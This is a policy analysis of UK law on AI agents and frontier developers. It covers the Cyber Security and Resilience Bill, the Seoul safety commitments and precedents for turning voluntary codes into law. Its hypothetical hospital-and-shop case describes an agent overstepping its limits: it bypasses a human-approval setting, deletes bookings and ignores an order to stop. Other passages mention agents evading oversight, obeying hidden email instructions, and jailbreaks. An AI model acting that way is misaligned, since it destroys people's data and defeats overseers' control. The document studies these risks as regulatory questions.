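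An older offence might apply to Developer C, which removes the safeguards from other people's models. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to supply a program or data believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. Prosecutors would have a reasonable case if C advertised its modified model as good at breaking into company networks, but a much weaker one if C offered the same model to novelists who wanted fewer refusals.

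Offences like these apply to C without burdening the three-person firm. But prosecutors have to prove what C intended or believed, and they have to find C, who may be anonymous or abroad. By then other people will have copied the model.

### Whom the cyber rules cover

The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (NIS Regulations) put duties on organisations that the public depends on, whatever software they use. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* lists energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, along with online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services. These organisations must take proportionate steps to secure their systems and must report incidents that significantly disrupt their services. Twelve regulators enforce the regulations.

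The rules cover human error, equipment failure and power cuts as well as hacking, if these affect the systems that keep a service running. They could therefore already cover an AI agent damaging a hospital's records by mistake.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend the regulations to data centres, companies that manage electricity use by smart appliances, and managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Lords that managed service providers attract attackers because they have deep access to their customers' systems. Many AI agents need the same kind of access, and the company behind an agent can be tiny.

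The regulations leave out small and micro digital providers. They use a European definition from 2003, under which a small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and either a turnover or a balance sheet total of no more than €10 million. A micro enterprise has fewer than 10 staff and no more than €2 million on either measure. A company must also count staff and turnover at linked companies, so a large group cannot avoid the regulations by putting its cloud service in a small subsidiary. The bill takes the same approach to managed service providers, covering only medium and large ones.

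The word "either" makes the exclusion generous to software companies. A firm with 45 staff, a turnover of €30 million and a balance sheet total of €8 million is still small under this definition. Few restaurants or factories fit that description, but an AI company easily could, since it can serve thousands of customers with few staff.

An MP raised much the same point, about how far technology businesses can grow with few staff, when a Commons committee examined the bill in February 2026. The minister, Narayan, accepted that size was not "a complete or perfect proxy" for risk, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026). He said regulators could still bring in smaller companies by designating them as critical suppliers.

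In its summary, the UK government illustrates the need for this power with a June 2024 attack on a company that ran pathology services for the NHS. Hospitals postponed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures, and the disruption contributed to a patient's death. Designation works well for a company like that, because a regulator can see in advance that hospitals depend on it. It is less suited to a new AI product that forty hospitals have adopted in six months, since the regulator may not know the company behind it exists.

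A designated supplier also needs duties to comply with. The government plans to set out the detail in later regulations, and this part of the bill will not come into force until it does.

### The clause on AI agents

Ministers added nothing about AI agents until the bill had nearly finished its passage. They had introduced the bill on 12 November 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Explanatory Notes* (2025). MPs approved it on 16 June 2026, and it went to the Lords the next day (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a month later.

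On 12 October the government promised to explore stronger protection for services such as hospitals and utilities against AI risks. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) mentions "loss of control", in which autonomous AI systems evade human oversight, and a way to report near misses. It also warns that an incident with AI agents could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that ministers tabled an amendment on 19 October. The Lords agreed to it on 26 October, though some peers wanted the bill to go further.

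Two weeks is very quick for a power of this kind. Two Lords committees, on constitutional questions and delegated powers, had reported on the bill in July, three months before the clause appeared. Just before the Lords debate, Smith complained that it would probably be the only real chance to examine the clause. MPs also consider the Lords' changes, but those debates are usually short.

The clause gives the government powers and leaves the duties to later regulations, which Telecompaper reports will follow a consultation with industry. As Smith describes it, the government could inspect AI companies, test their systems, require developers to test their own models, and impose sanctions on those that refused. These are close to the compulsory powers AISI has never had. But the bill exists to protect essential services, so a power to investigate why a hospital's AI agent failed would not let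 the government examine every new frontier model before release.

The bill places duties on "regulated persons", meaning operators of essential services, digital and managed service providers above the size limit, and suppliers that a regulator has designated as critical. Inspectors under the 2018 regulations can already enter business premises, demand documents and question staff. To inspect an AI agent, they would also need its logs, the instructions it received and perhaps access to the model, which may be on a developer's servers in California.

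Much depends on how the regulations define loss of control. An agent that gets round a restriction and carries on working is a clear case. It is less clear whether the term should include an agent that misses an order to stop because its connection has dropped, or one that obeys instructions a criminal has hidden in an email, so that control passes from the hospital to the criminal.

Near misses are harder still. An agent may try a forbidden action many times a day, and its software may block every attempt. If a hospital had to report them all, the regulator would receive thousands of useless reports. Limiting reports to attempts that nearly hurt somebody would require the hospital to judge what the agent might have done next. The Cabinet Office has promised to work out the details with the operators who would have to apply the rules, which seems wise.

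The bill does not appear to have become law. KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026) still described it as a bill on 9 December, and cited a report in The Record that nobody expects enforcement before 2028. Royal Assent, which turns a bill into an Act, would bring only a few parts into force. The new rules on incident reporting, managed service providers and critical suppliers would take effect only after further regulations.

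### Could a foreign model developer be a critical supplier?

Press reports differ on whether these powers extend to the companies that build the models. Smith wrote that if an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it is based. The Register reported that the makers of foundation models are not automatically covered. The two reports can both be right, because a company becomes a critical supplier only if a regulator designates it under conditions set in the bill.

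As introduced, the bill lets a regulator designate a company that supplies goods or services directly to an organisation the regime covers. The supplier must rely on network and information systems to provide them. An incident affecting those systems must be capable of disrupting the essential or digital service, with a significant effect on the economy or daily life in at least part of the country.

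Suppose an electricity company rents a model from OpenAI and uses it to help balance the grid. OpenAI supplies the service directly and runs it on its own servers, and a failure there might cut off power to a large area. The energy regulator could probably designate OpenAI. Being an American company would not exempt it. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the bill covers the companies it brings in if they provide the relevant services in the UK, even if they are established elsewhere. If the electricity company used the model only to draft letters to customers, OpenAI would not meet the conditions for designation.

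Smith's claim is weaker for open-weight models. If the electricity company downloads Developer B's model and runs it on its own computers, B may not be supplying it with anything in the ordinary sense. The copy would keep working even if B's systems failed completely, so it is hard to see how an incident on those systems could disrupt the power supply. B would probably not meet the bill's conditions even if the model itself were unsafe, because those conditions suit a supplier whose service might stop working.

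Ministers could later change this answer, because the bill lets them add sectors and requirements by regulations, and the regulations under the AI clause may treat developers differently. Under the current conditions, The Register's account better describes what most developers should expect, while Smith's fairly describes what could happen to a few.

### The same failure in a hospital and a shop

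According to Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity*, the cyber security laws that apply to an AI agent depend on what it does, where it operates and who uses it. A hypothetical failure shows how much difference these factors can make.

A company with 12 staff sells an agent that manages bookings and orders supplies. It built the agent on a model it rents from Developer A, the large laboratory. Its customers include an NHS hospital in England and a bicycle repair shop. One Friday night the agent classifies hundreds of bookings as duplicates. A setting is meant to require human approval before anything is deleted, but the agent bypasses it and deletes the bookings. It then keeps going after somebody tells it to stop.

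By Saturday morning the hospital has lost 600 outpatient appointments and some of its scheduled operations. The shop has lost 40 repair bookings and has £9,000 of inner tubes on order.

| | Hospital | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Under the cyber rules? | Yes, NHS trusts are | No, retail is not one of the sectors |
| Report to a cyber regulator? | Yes, if the disruption is significant | No |
| Report lost personal data? | Yes, unless the loss is unlikely to put people at risk | Yes, on the same test |
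| Who could investigate under the cyber rules? | The health department | Nobody |
| Who could claim? | Patients harmed by carelessness | Customers under consumer law, and the shop under its contract |

Under the bill's new reporting rules, a hospital that discovered the problem at 8 a.m. on Saturday would have to give a first warning by 8 a.m. on Sunday and a fuller report by 8 a.m. on Tuesday. If a nurse had stopped the agent on Friday before it deleted anything, the hospital might have nothing to report. Ministers are considering near-miss rules to cover such cases.

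The company that made the agent is too small to have duties as a digital or managed service provider. The health department could designate the company as a critical supplier, but would have to show that a failure could have a significant effect on daily life in some part of the country. Disruption to one hospital's appointments might not meet that test, but the department would find it much easier to make the case if 80 hospitals used the agent.

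Developer A is harder to bring in, even though the decision to delete the bookings came from its model. It supplies the small company and has no direct dealings with the hospital. The small company is not a regulated person, so A cannot be designated for supplying it. If the company grew to 60 staff and became a regulated managed service provider, A would be a direct supplier to a regulated organisation, and the Information Commission, which would regulate the company, could consider designating A. An exclusion meant to spare small firms can therefore also exclude a very large developer that supplies them.

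The bill would not cover the shop even if it were a national chain. Narayan told MPs that supermarkets and other businesses "should take steps" to protect themselves, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting)*, but the bill focuses on services with little or no alternative, such as the NHS. That limit is reasonable, because customers can usually find another bicycle shop. But the agent might fail in fifty shops before it fails in a hospital. The shopkeepers would complain to the company that sold it to them, and nobody would have to report the failures to a cyber regulator.

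## Why company promises are hard to write as legal duties

The bill that Peter Kyle promised in 2024 would have given legal force to promises such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that the total had reached twenty by February 2025.

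### What a drafter would find in the Seoul text

To turn a promise into a duty, a drafter has to specify who must comply, what they must do and to what standard, what evidence would show a breach, and what the penalty is. The table shows an attempt to do this for three of the promises, using the wording in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

| Promise | What the company must do | Standard | Evidence |
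|---|---|---|---|
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Define how much severe risk it will not accept | Its own, with "input from trusted actors" | Its published safety framework |
| Hold back a model that exceeds them | Not develop or deploy the model | Safeguards cannot bring the risk below the threshold | Its own risk assessment |
| Publish how it does this | Explain its methods and the part outsiders play | Openness, with exceptions for danger and commercial secrets | Whatever it publishes |

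None of the commitments in the table carries a penalty, and all of them apply only to the signatories' frontier models, so the table has no columns for penalties or for who must comply.

Z.ai signed under its earlier name, Zhipu, but Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign. A law that only gave force to the promises would cover Z.ai and leave out Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in July. If Parliament added a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the law might cover Moonshot but might no longer hold Z.ai to a promise it has already made.

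The Seoul definition of frontier AI depends on how a model compares with the most advanced ones, and companies can use this to exclude their own products. In 2025 OpenAI decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because other OpenAI models beat it on many tests (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). On that reading, a company might have to publish a safety report only for its best model, even if most of its customers use the second best.

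### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

The signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable", but the text defines neither "severe" nor "intolerable". It does support outside checks, but rather weakly, stating that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve companies' published frameworks. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion of damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" and gave no figures. If Parliament made each company obey its own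 threshold, a model that could help terrorists do $50 billion of damage to a power grid while hurting very few people would exceed xAI's threshold but not OpenAI's.

None of the twelve companies combined the severity of a harm with its probability. A 1% chance of 5,000 deaths means 50 expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance means 0.005. A court could not tell from OpenAI's definition which of these risks the company had promised to prevent.

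Parliament could choose the numbers itself, but it would find little to copy in the frameworks, because no company had set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Dame Chi Onwurah told a parliamentary hearing in February 2026 that jailbreaks had overcome every system in tests AISI reported the previous December (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Parliament might outlaw every leading model if it demanded perfect safeguards, or achieve nothing if it set a target that today's models could easily meet.

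### The promise not to deploy

The strongest promise in the Seoul text is probably also the hardest to enforce. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. But each company sets the thresholds, chooses the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough, so it will rarely conclude that it has broken the promise. OpenAI's framework, for example, makes the company's leaders responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks".

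Even a company that wants to apply its threshold strictly may be unable to tell whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic (2026) described this problem when it explained changes to its policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

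Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway. A regulator that had to prove in court that the risk exceeded the threshold would probably have lost.

Parliament could reverse the burden of proof and require developers to show that their models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends something like this for the whole industry, with developers making a "strong argument" for safety and third parties deciding whether it is adequate. Nobody would then have to prove that a model was dangerous, but the third parties would still need a standard for judging those arguments. Anthropic accepts that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

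Such a duty would also depart from how Britain treats AI now. At the February hearing, Baroness Chakrabarti contrasted AI with medicines, which need approval before sale. Narayan replied that regulators mostly assess compliance after release, and that AISI's work with developers before release complements this. However, the Seoul promise is about stopping a release, which AISI's advice cannot do.

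### The promise to publish

Publication is easier to enforce, because a regulator can check whether a document exists. But the Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on an individual model. Companies can withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company makes that judgement itself, and it knows much more about its secrets than about the benefit to society.

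The signatories also promised to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders help to assess their models. A company could keep this promise by saying that no outsiders were involved. The signatories agreed to share more detailed information with trusted actors, including their "home governments", meaning those of the countries where they have their headquarters. None of the first sixteen signatories has its headquarters in Britain, so if Parliament copied this wording, British officials would have to rely on each company to count them as trusted.

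A drafter can make some of these promises much more precise. For instance, the signatories agreed to assess risks "as appropriate, before and during training", which could mean almost anything. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) replaces the phrase with a list of facts to report, including the expected start and end dates of training, the expected compute in FLOP, a description of the training data, the capabilities the company expects and the location of the computers. A regulator could check most of these against records. But the list is precise partly because it covers things that are easier to establish, and it would reveal much less about whether the safeguards worked.

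### How well companies have kept their promises

When companies met in Seoul, they had already been slow to keep an earlier promise. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024 three of them had yet to do so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The Commons science committee reported on 28 May (Lewis Silkin) that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release. It called on the next government to name any developer that had refused and report its justification (Rowe, in *MPs on AI*).

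AISI's access to unreleased models later improved without a law. At the hearing in February 2026, Narayan described this access as "unparalleled globally" and saw no reason to change AISI's institutional design. But that September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic check of an earlier set of promises. Sixteen companies made eight commitments to the American government in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every company on every question, and the whole team settled disagreements.

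The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% is consistent with the individual scores it describes.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some high scores are also misleading. The average for watermarking and related measures was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or images received full marks. The average among the eight that did was 84%. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their judgements, and vague wording was a main cause. A court would face the same difficulty when deciding whether to fine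 a company.

The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the effect of vague wording. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 and soon made it available to hundreds of millions of free users. According to TIME, it published a model card, a document that usually includes safety results, 22 days after the release. A fuller version on 28 April mentioned outside testers without naming them. Google later told the magazine that it had given AISI the model only after releasing it.

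In PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (29 August 2025), 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. (The campaign group's page now lists 63.) Google replied that it was keeping the commitments. In April, a Google executive had said that the model release in dispute was "experimental" and that the company had already run safety tests. The letter rejected this label, arguing that a model is deployed once anyone on the internet can use it.

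The Seoul text does not define "deployment", though the parliamentarians' reading of the word was the common-sense one. The text requires a risk assessment before deployment, which Google said it had done, and outside evaluation only "as appropriate". It gives no date for publishing the results, so PauseAI's background paper accused Google of violating only the spirit of the first promise. Its stronger complaint was that Google had promised to explain whether governments took part in the testing but had not done so, even when reporters asked. Asked about the case in July, the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected signatories "to stand by their agreements" (Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025)).

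It is easier to establish whether a company has published a framework at all. The signatories promised to do so by the Paris summit of February 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* counted at least 12 companies with published or announced frameworks by November 2025, more than half of them from that year, which suggests the deadline had some effect. But eight of the 20 signatories had published nothing that met the promise, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices.

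The newest assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Z.ai still had no published framework, more than a year after the deadline. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute campaigns for stronger controls on AI and that several reviewers share its concerns. The grades are therefore partly a judgement about how much safety is enough. The index's finding that four leading companies had weakened their promises to pause is easier to check, because some of the old and new texts are public.

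### How companies have rewritten their frameworks

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. The current version separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its public goals for improving safety are "not hard commitments".

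Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy added requirements that Anthropic publish risk reports every three to six months and, in some circumstances, have outside experts review them. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders nevertheless thought the company had broken its word, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything.

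The Seoul text allows signatories to change their approaches if they publish their reasons, and Anthropic published its reasons at length. But the promise not to deploy a model with intolerable risks has no exception for what competitors do, so Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with that promise. Anthropic could perhaps reply that a risk is intolerable only if stopping would reduce it, and the Seoul definitions don't rule out that reading.

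Stelling and colleagues compared two other revisions line by line. In February 2025 xAI promised to have outside testers check its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies. The August version omitted the testing promise and said the company "may notify" law enforcement. Google DeepMind's earlier framework treated AI as dangerous if it substantially accelerated AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, but the later one omitted the figure. Google also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and allowed itself to justify a release by comparing its risks with those of competitors' models.

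Google's revision retreated in some respects, but it also extended the framework to manipulation and to models used inside the company. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may tighten its internal practice while simplifying what it publishes. Outsiders cannot tell whether this has happened unless the company explains each change. Drafters face a more basic problem, because if they write a duty to follow "the company's framework", they have to specify which version applies and who may change it.

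### Outside assessors inside the companies

The strongest voluntary practice is now to place outside evaluators within the company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

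OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This is a large improvement on a year earlier, when Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies zero on whether they promised not to interfere with outside findings. The agreements are also much closer to something a drafter could use, because they settle who gets access and who controls the report. Their weak point is redaction, since a company could define confidentiality broadly enough to remove an embarrassing finding. A delay of even a few weeks could also mean that a report comes out after the release it was about.

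The comparison with banks is also limited because a bank examiner works for a regulator and the bank cannot refuse to be examined, whereas METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it is examining. The agreements also cover only two developers, both of which already scored well on most measures, and leave out xAI and Z.ai.

### The incentive to promise less

A company that expects its promises to become law has a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer promises to test its safeguards every month and has a 5% chance of missing any given test. It would miss an average of 0.6 tests a year. While the promise is voluntary, a missed test may cause some embarrassment. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a developer breaking its own framework under California's SB 53. If each missed test counted, fines of up to $1 million each would cost a large developer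 up to $600,000 a year on average. A rival that promised to test "as appropriate" would face almost no such risk.

A $600,000 fine would hardly matter to a company with billions in revenue, so small fines may not do much to discourage companies from making promises about testing. Companies have more reason to avoid an enforceable promise to withhold a model, because one delayed release could cost far more than any fine in SB 53. Leading companies have weakened this promise, which is the one a frontier law would most need.

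The timing fits this argument but doesn't prove it. xAI softened its framework the month before SB 53 became law, and other companies revised theirs as American and European rules approached. But competition was also intensifying, and the American government had turned against regulation. Anthropic cited both as reasons for revising its framework, along with the ambiguity of its tests. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies, including xAI, had published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached. Laws that require a framework but let the company choose most of the promises in it could well produce longer documents with weaker promises.

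Anthropic's way round this problem is to describe its main policy as voluntary and keep a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal requirements. The main policy deliberately does not adopt SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Separating the two documents lets a company keep setting ambitious goals without worrying that each one will become a legal duty, but a regulator may then be able to enforce only the less ambitious document.

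A good reply to the incentive argument is that a careful company gains when the law binds its rivals. Suppose safeguards delay each of a developer's releases by two months. The developer loses customers during those months if its competitors don't take the same care. If the law required the same safeguards of everyone, they would still cost money, but no developer would fall behind. This is Anthropic's stated position. It wants third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers, and has made some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that competitors are doing the same. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators.

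The reply works only if the law covers the competitors that matter. A British Act that bound OpenAI and Anthropic but not Moonshot would leave the first two with much of the disadvantage they complain about. Binding foreign developers also carries a risk for Britain, because they might give AISI less access.

Parliament could also set a minimum that applied whatever a company's latest framework promised, using existing frameworks as evidence of what is feasible. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best promise any competitor had made on each of their 65 criteria would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. For example, G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, had promised yearly external audits, so a much larger developer would find it hard to argue that an audit was impossible. However, companies behind the frontier may promise more freely when nobody is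 pressing them to deliver.

### Why a large company's code may not fit a small one

Many of the practices in these frameworks assume a large organisation. Stelling and colleagues took some of their criteria from aviation, nuclear power and banking, and looked for an executive in charge of risk, a risk committee, internal auditors and a board that could overrule management. In the three-person firm with its legal model, which is half the size of METR's team at Anthropic, the same people would have to fill every role, and none of them could independently check the others.

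Small developers often have a different kind of business from large ones, which adds to the difficulty caused by their size. The White House commitments included protecting unreleased model weights from theft, but several signatories mostly used other companies' models. For Z.ai or Mistral, which publish their weights, this protection matters only until release. Mistral told Axios that the Future of Life Institute's index penalised open-source developers like itself, because businesses that use its models can add the safety controls they need. This objection is fair for some of the index's measures, but it does not explain why Mistral has yet to publish the full framework it promised at Seoul.

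The White House text shows how easily a definition written for large companies can go wrong when smaller ones sign. The promises seven companies made in July 2023 applied to models more powerful than the best in the industry. Eight more companies joined in September, and the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the company's own best. A company well behind the frontier might have had no model covered by the July wording, but under the September wording it took on the same promises as OpenAI whenever it improved on its own best model, however weak that was.

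Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten signatories averaged 41%. The Forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments, and its members have more staff to document what they do, so some of the gap probably reflects differences in paperwork. If Parliament turned the members' habits into a legal standard, smaller companies could break the law for lacking documents that would not make their models safer.

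Large companies might not mind that. Mistral complained of "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else", and any firm that helps write the rules can favour duties it already meets. Anthropic's policy does recommend sparing smaller developers "unnecessary compliance burden", though only in a footnote. But exempting them from every duty would go too far. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of testing, so a smaller company can do some of this work without copying a much larger one's committees and officers.

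## Legal routes from a voluntary code to a binding duty

Parliament could bind frontier developers without copying a single company's document into law. British, American and European legislators have turned voluntary codes into duties in several ways. These differ mainly in who has to prove a breach and who can change the rules afterwards.

| Technique | What counts as a breach | Who has to prove it | Who can update it |
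|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the promise into an Act | Not doing what the words require | The regulator | Parliament, with another Act |
| Require a safety framework | Not publishing one, or not following it | The regulator, using the company's own text | The company |
| Broad duty, with a code that counts as compliance | Failing in the broad duty | The regulator, though a company that followed the code is safe | Whoever writes the code |
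| Duty to have regard to a code | Ignoring the code without a good reason | The company gives its reasons, and the regulator shows they are inadequate | Whoever writes the code |
| Delegated powers | Whatever the regulations say | Usually the regulator | Ministers, with new regulations |

Most real laws combine at least two of these.

### Copying a promise into an Act

Parliament can write a voluntary promise into an Act as a duty, such as "a developer must give AISI access to each new frontier model 30 days before releasing it". A regulator would need little more than the dates of access and release to prove a breach. But if 30 days proved too short for proper testing, ministers would need another Act to change the number, and they might wait years for parliamentary time.

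Few of the Seoul promises suit this approach, because their wording leaves most of the judgements to the companies. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute called the promises sensible but warned that not all would convert easily into legal requirements. It advised the government against writing any existing set of commitments into an Act, and preferred an open-ended process for deciding what the duties should be.

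### Three of the thirteen device security guidelines

Ministers turned part of a voluntary code into law when they regulated internet-connected household devices, such as cameras, baby monitors and door locks. The UK Government's *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* (2018) contained 13 guidelines for manufacturers and other firms. It gave priority to the first three, on default passwords, reports of security flaws and software updates.

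*Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021), the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's assessment of the costs and benefits of a law, estimated that only 1.8% of manufacturers had publicly committed to the code's security requirements, or about three of the 170 it expected a law to cover. The department considered a voluntary security label but expected few companies to use it, and chose to make the code's first three guidelines compulsory. According to a presentation published by the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, the National Cyber Security Centre believed these three would make the "most fundamental difference" to how vulnerable the devices were.

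The password guideline was carried into law most fully. The code said that every device's password should be unique. The UK Government's *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023), the regulations that replaced it, require a password that is unique to the device or chosen by the user. They also ban several ways of making passwords unique but easy to guess, such as numbering them "password1" and "password2" or taking them from an unencrypted serial number. Passwords must not otherwise be easier to guess than good practice allows, judged by what a skilled and experienced cryptographer would do.

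The other two guidelines lost their most important parts when they became law. The code said companies should act on reported flaws "in a timely manner". The regulations require a manufacturer to publish a contact address and say when people who report a flaw will hear back, but they don't require it to fix the flaw. The code also called for timely updates. Under the regulations, a manufacturer must publish the date until which it will provide security updates, and cannot bring that date forward, but it can choose any date, even one within two months of the sale.

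The provisions that became law were mostly ones an inspector can check by looking at the device or the manufacturer's website. A frontier AI law drafted in the same way would probably require a published safety framework and an address for reporting dangers, but leave out the promise to hold back a dangerous model.

The conversion from voluntary code to binding duty took five and a half years, from October 2018 to April 2024. Small firms got no exemption, although the department estimated that 72% of manufacturers were small. The regulations instead exempt types of product, such as laptops and medical devices that other rules cover. This seems reasonable, because publishing an email address costs a small firm very little. The department put the net cost to business at £23.9 million a year and the benefits at about £7 billion over ten years. The benefits figure depends on the department's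 assumption that the rules would halve the number of cyber crimes involved, so it reflects what the department hoped for more than what the rules have done.

Manufacturers can also comply by meeting an international standard, and amendments now let them rely on security labels from Japan or Singapore. Ministers can make such changes fairly quickly. They laid one set of amendments before Parliament on 13 October 2025 and asked the Lords to approve it on 24 November, according to Westminster Brief's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) (Amendment)* (2025).

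### The groceries code and its missing enforcer

The largest supermarkets never had much choice about the code that governs how they treat their suppliers, although it is often used as an example of a voluntary code that became law. In 2000 the Competition Commission, then the regulator that investigated whole markets, identified 27 practices that harmed suppliers or worked against the public interest. According to the Economics Network's *Supermarkets under scrutiny*, the Commission recommended a "non-voluntary" code, which retailers and suppliers' representatives would draft together. The code applied to chains with at least 8% of the market. The law firm CMS says it bound Asda, Sainsbury's and Tesco, and that Morrisons agreed to be bound after taking over Safeway.

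The code was already compulsory for the biggest firms, but it still disappointed the people it was meant to protect. 4NI's *OFT to audit supermarkets in review of code of practice* (2004) reports that 80% to 85% of respondents to a 2004 Office of Fair Trading review said the code had not changed the supermarkets' behaviour. The review found no hard evidence for this, and a later audit found that the supermarkets were mostly complying.

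The Office of Fair Trading's *The grocery market* (2006) recorded complaints that the supermarket code's standards were not specific enough and that suppliers seemed reluctant to report breaches, perhaps because they feared losing business. A supermarket can easily comply with a vague standard, and the regulator said it could not act on anonymous stories. A frontier AI code could have much the same problems, since the people who know most about a developer's breaches usually work for it or sell to it.

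The Competition Commission dealt with both complaints in its *Groceries Market Investigation* (2008). It kept the old code as a base and added specific bans, for example on changing supply terms retrospectively. It also required retailers to keep written records of their agreements, appoint a compliance officer and accept binding arbitration. These changes made breaches easier to prove, because suppliers no longer had to rely on their memory of phone calls. The commission also extended the code to every retail group with annual UK grocery turnover above £1 billion.

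The Competition Commission wanted the retailers to agree to an ombudsman, and recommended that the government create one if they did not. The new code took effect in February 2010, but it had no enforcer until June 2013, when an Act of Parliament created the Groceries Code Adjudicator. The retailers fund the Adjudicator through a levy. It could not fine them until a further order was made in 2015, thirteen years after the first code came into force.

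The Department for Business and Trade's *Statutory Review of the Groceries Code Adjudicator* (2026) reports that 79% of suppliers had problems covered by the code in 2014 and 30% in 2025. The proportion then rose slightly in 2025/26, according to the Groceries Code Adjudicator's *GCA publishes 2025/26 annual report*. It is hard to say how much of the overall improvement is due to the law, because the survey began after the Adjudicator started work and there is no figure from before then.

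Amazon provides some better evidence. It came under the code in 2022, and in 2023 suppliers gave it a compliance score of 59%. By 2025 its score had risen to 66%, while the average for all the retailers was 93%. Companies that have been under the code for years do seem to comply with it better, although Amazon's lower score may also reflect how its business differs from a supermarket's.

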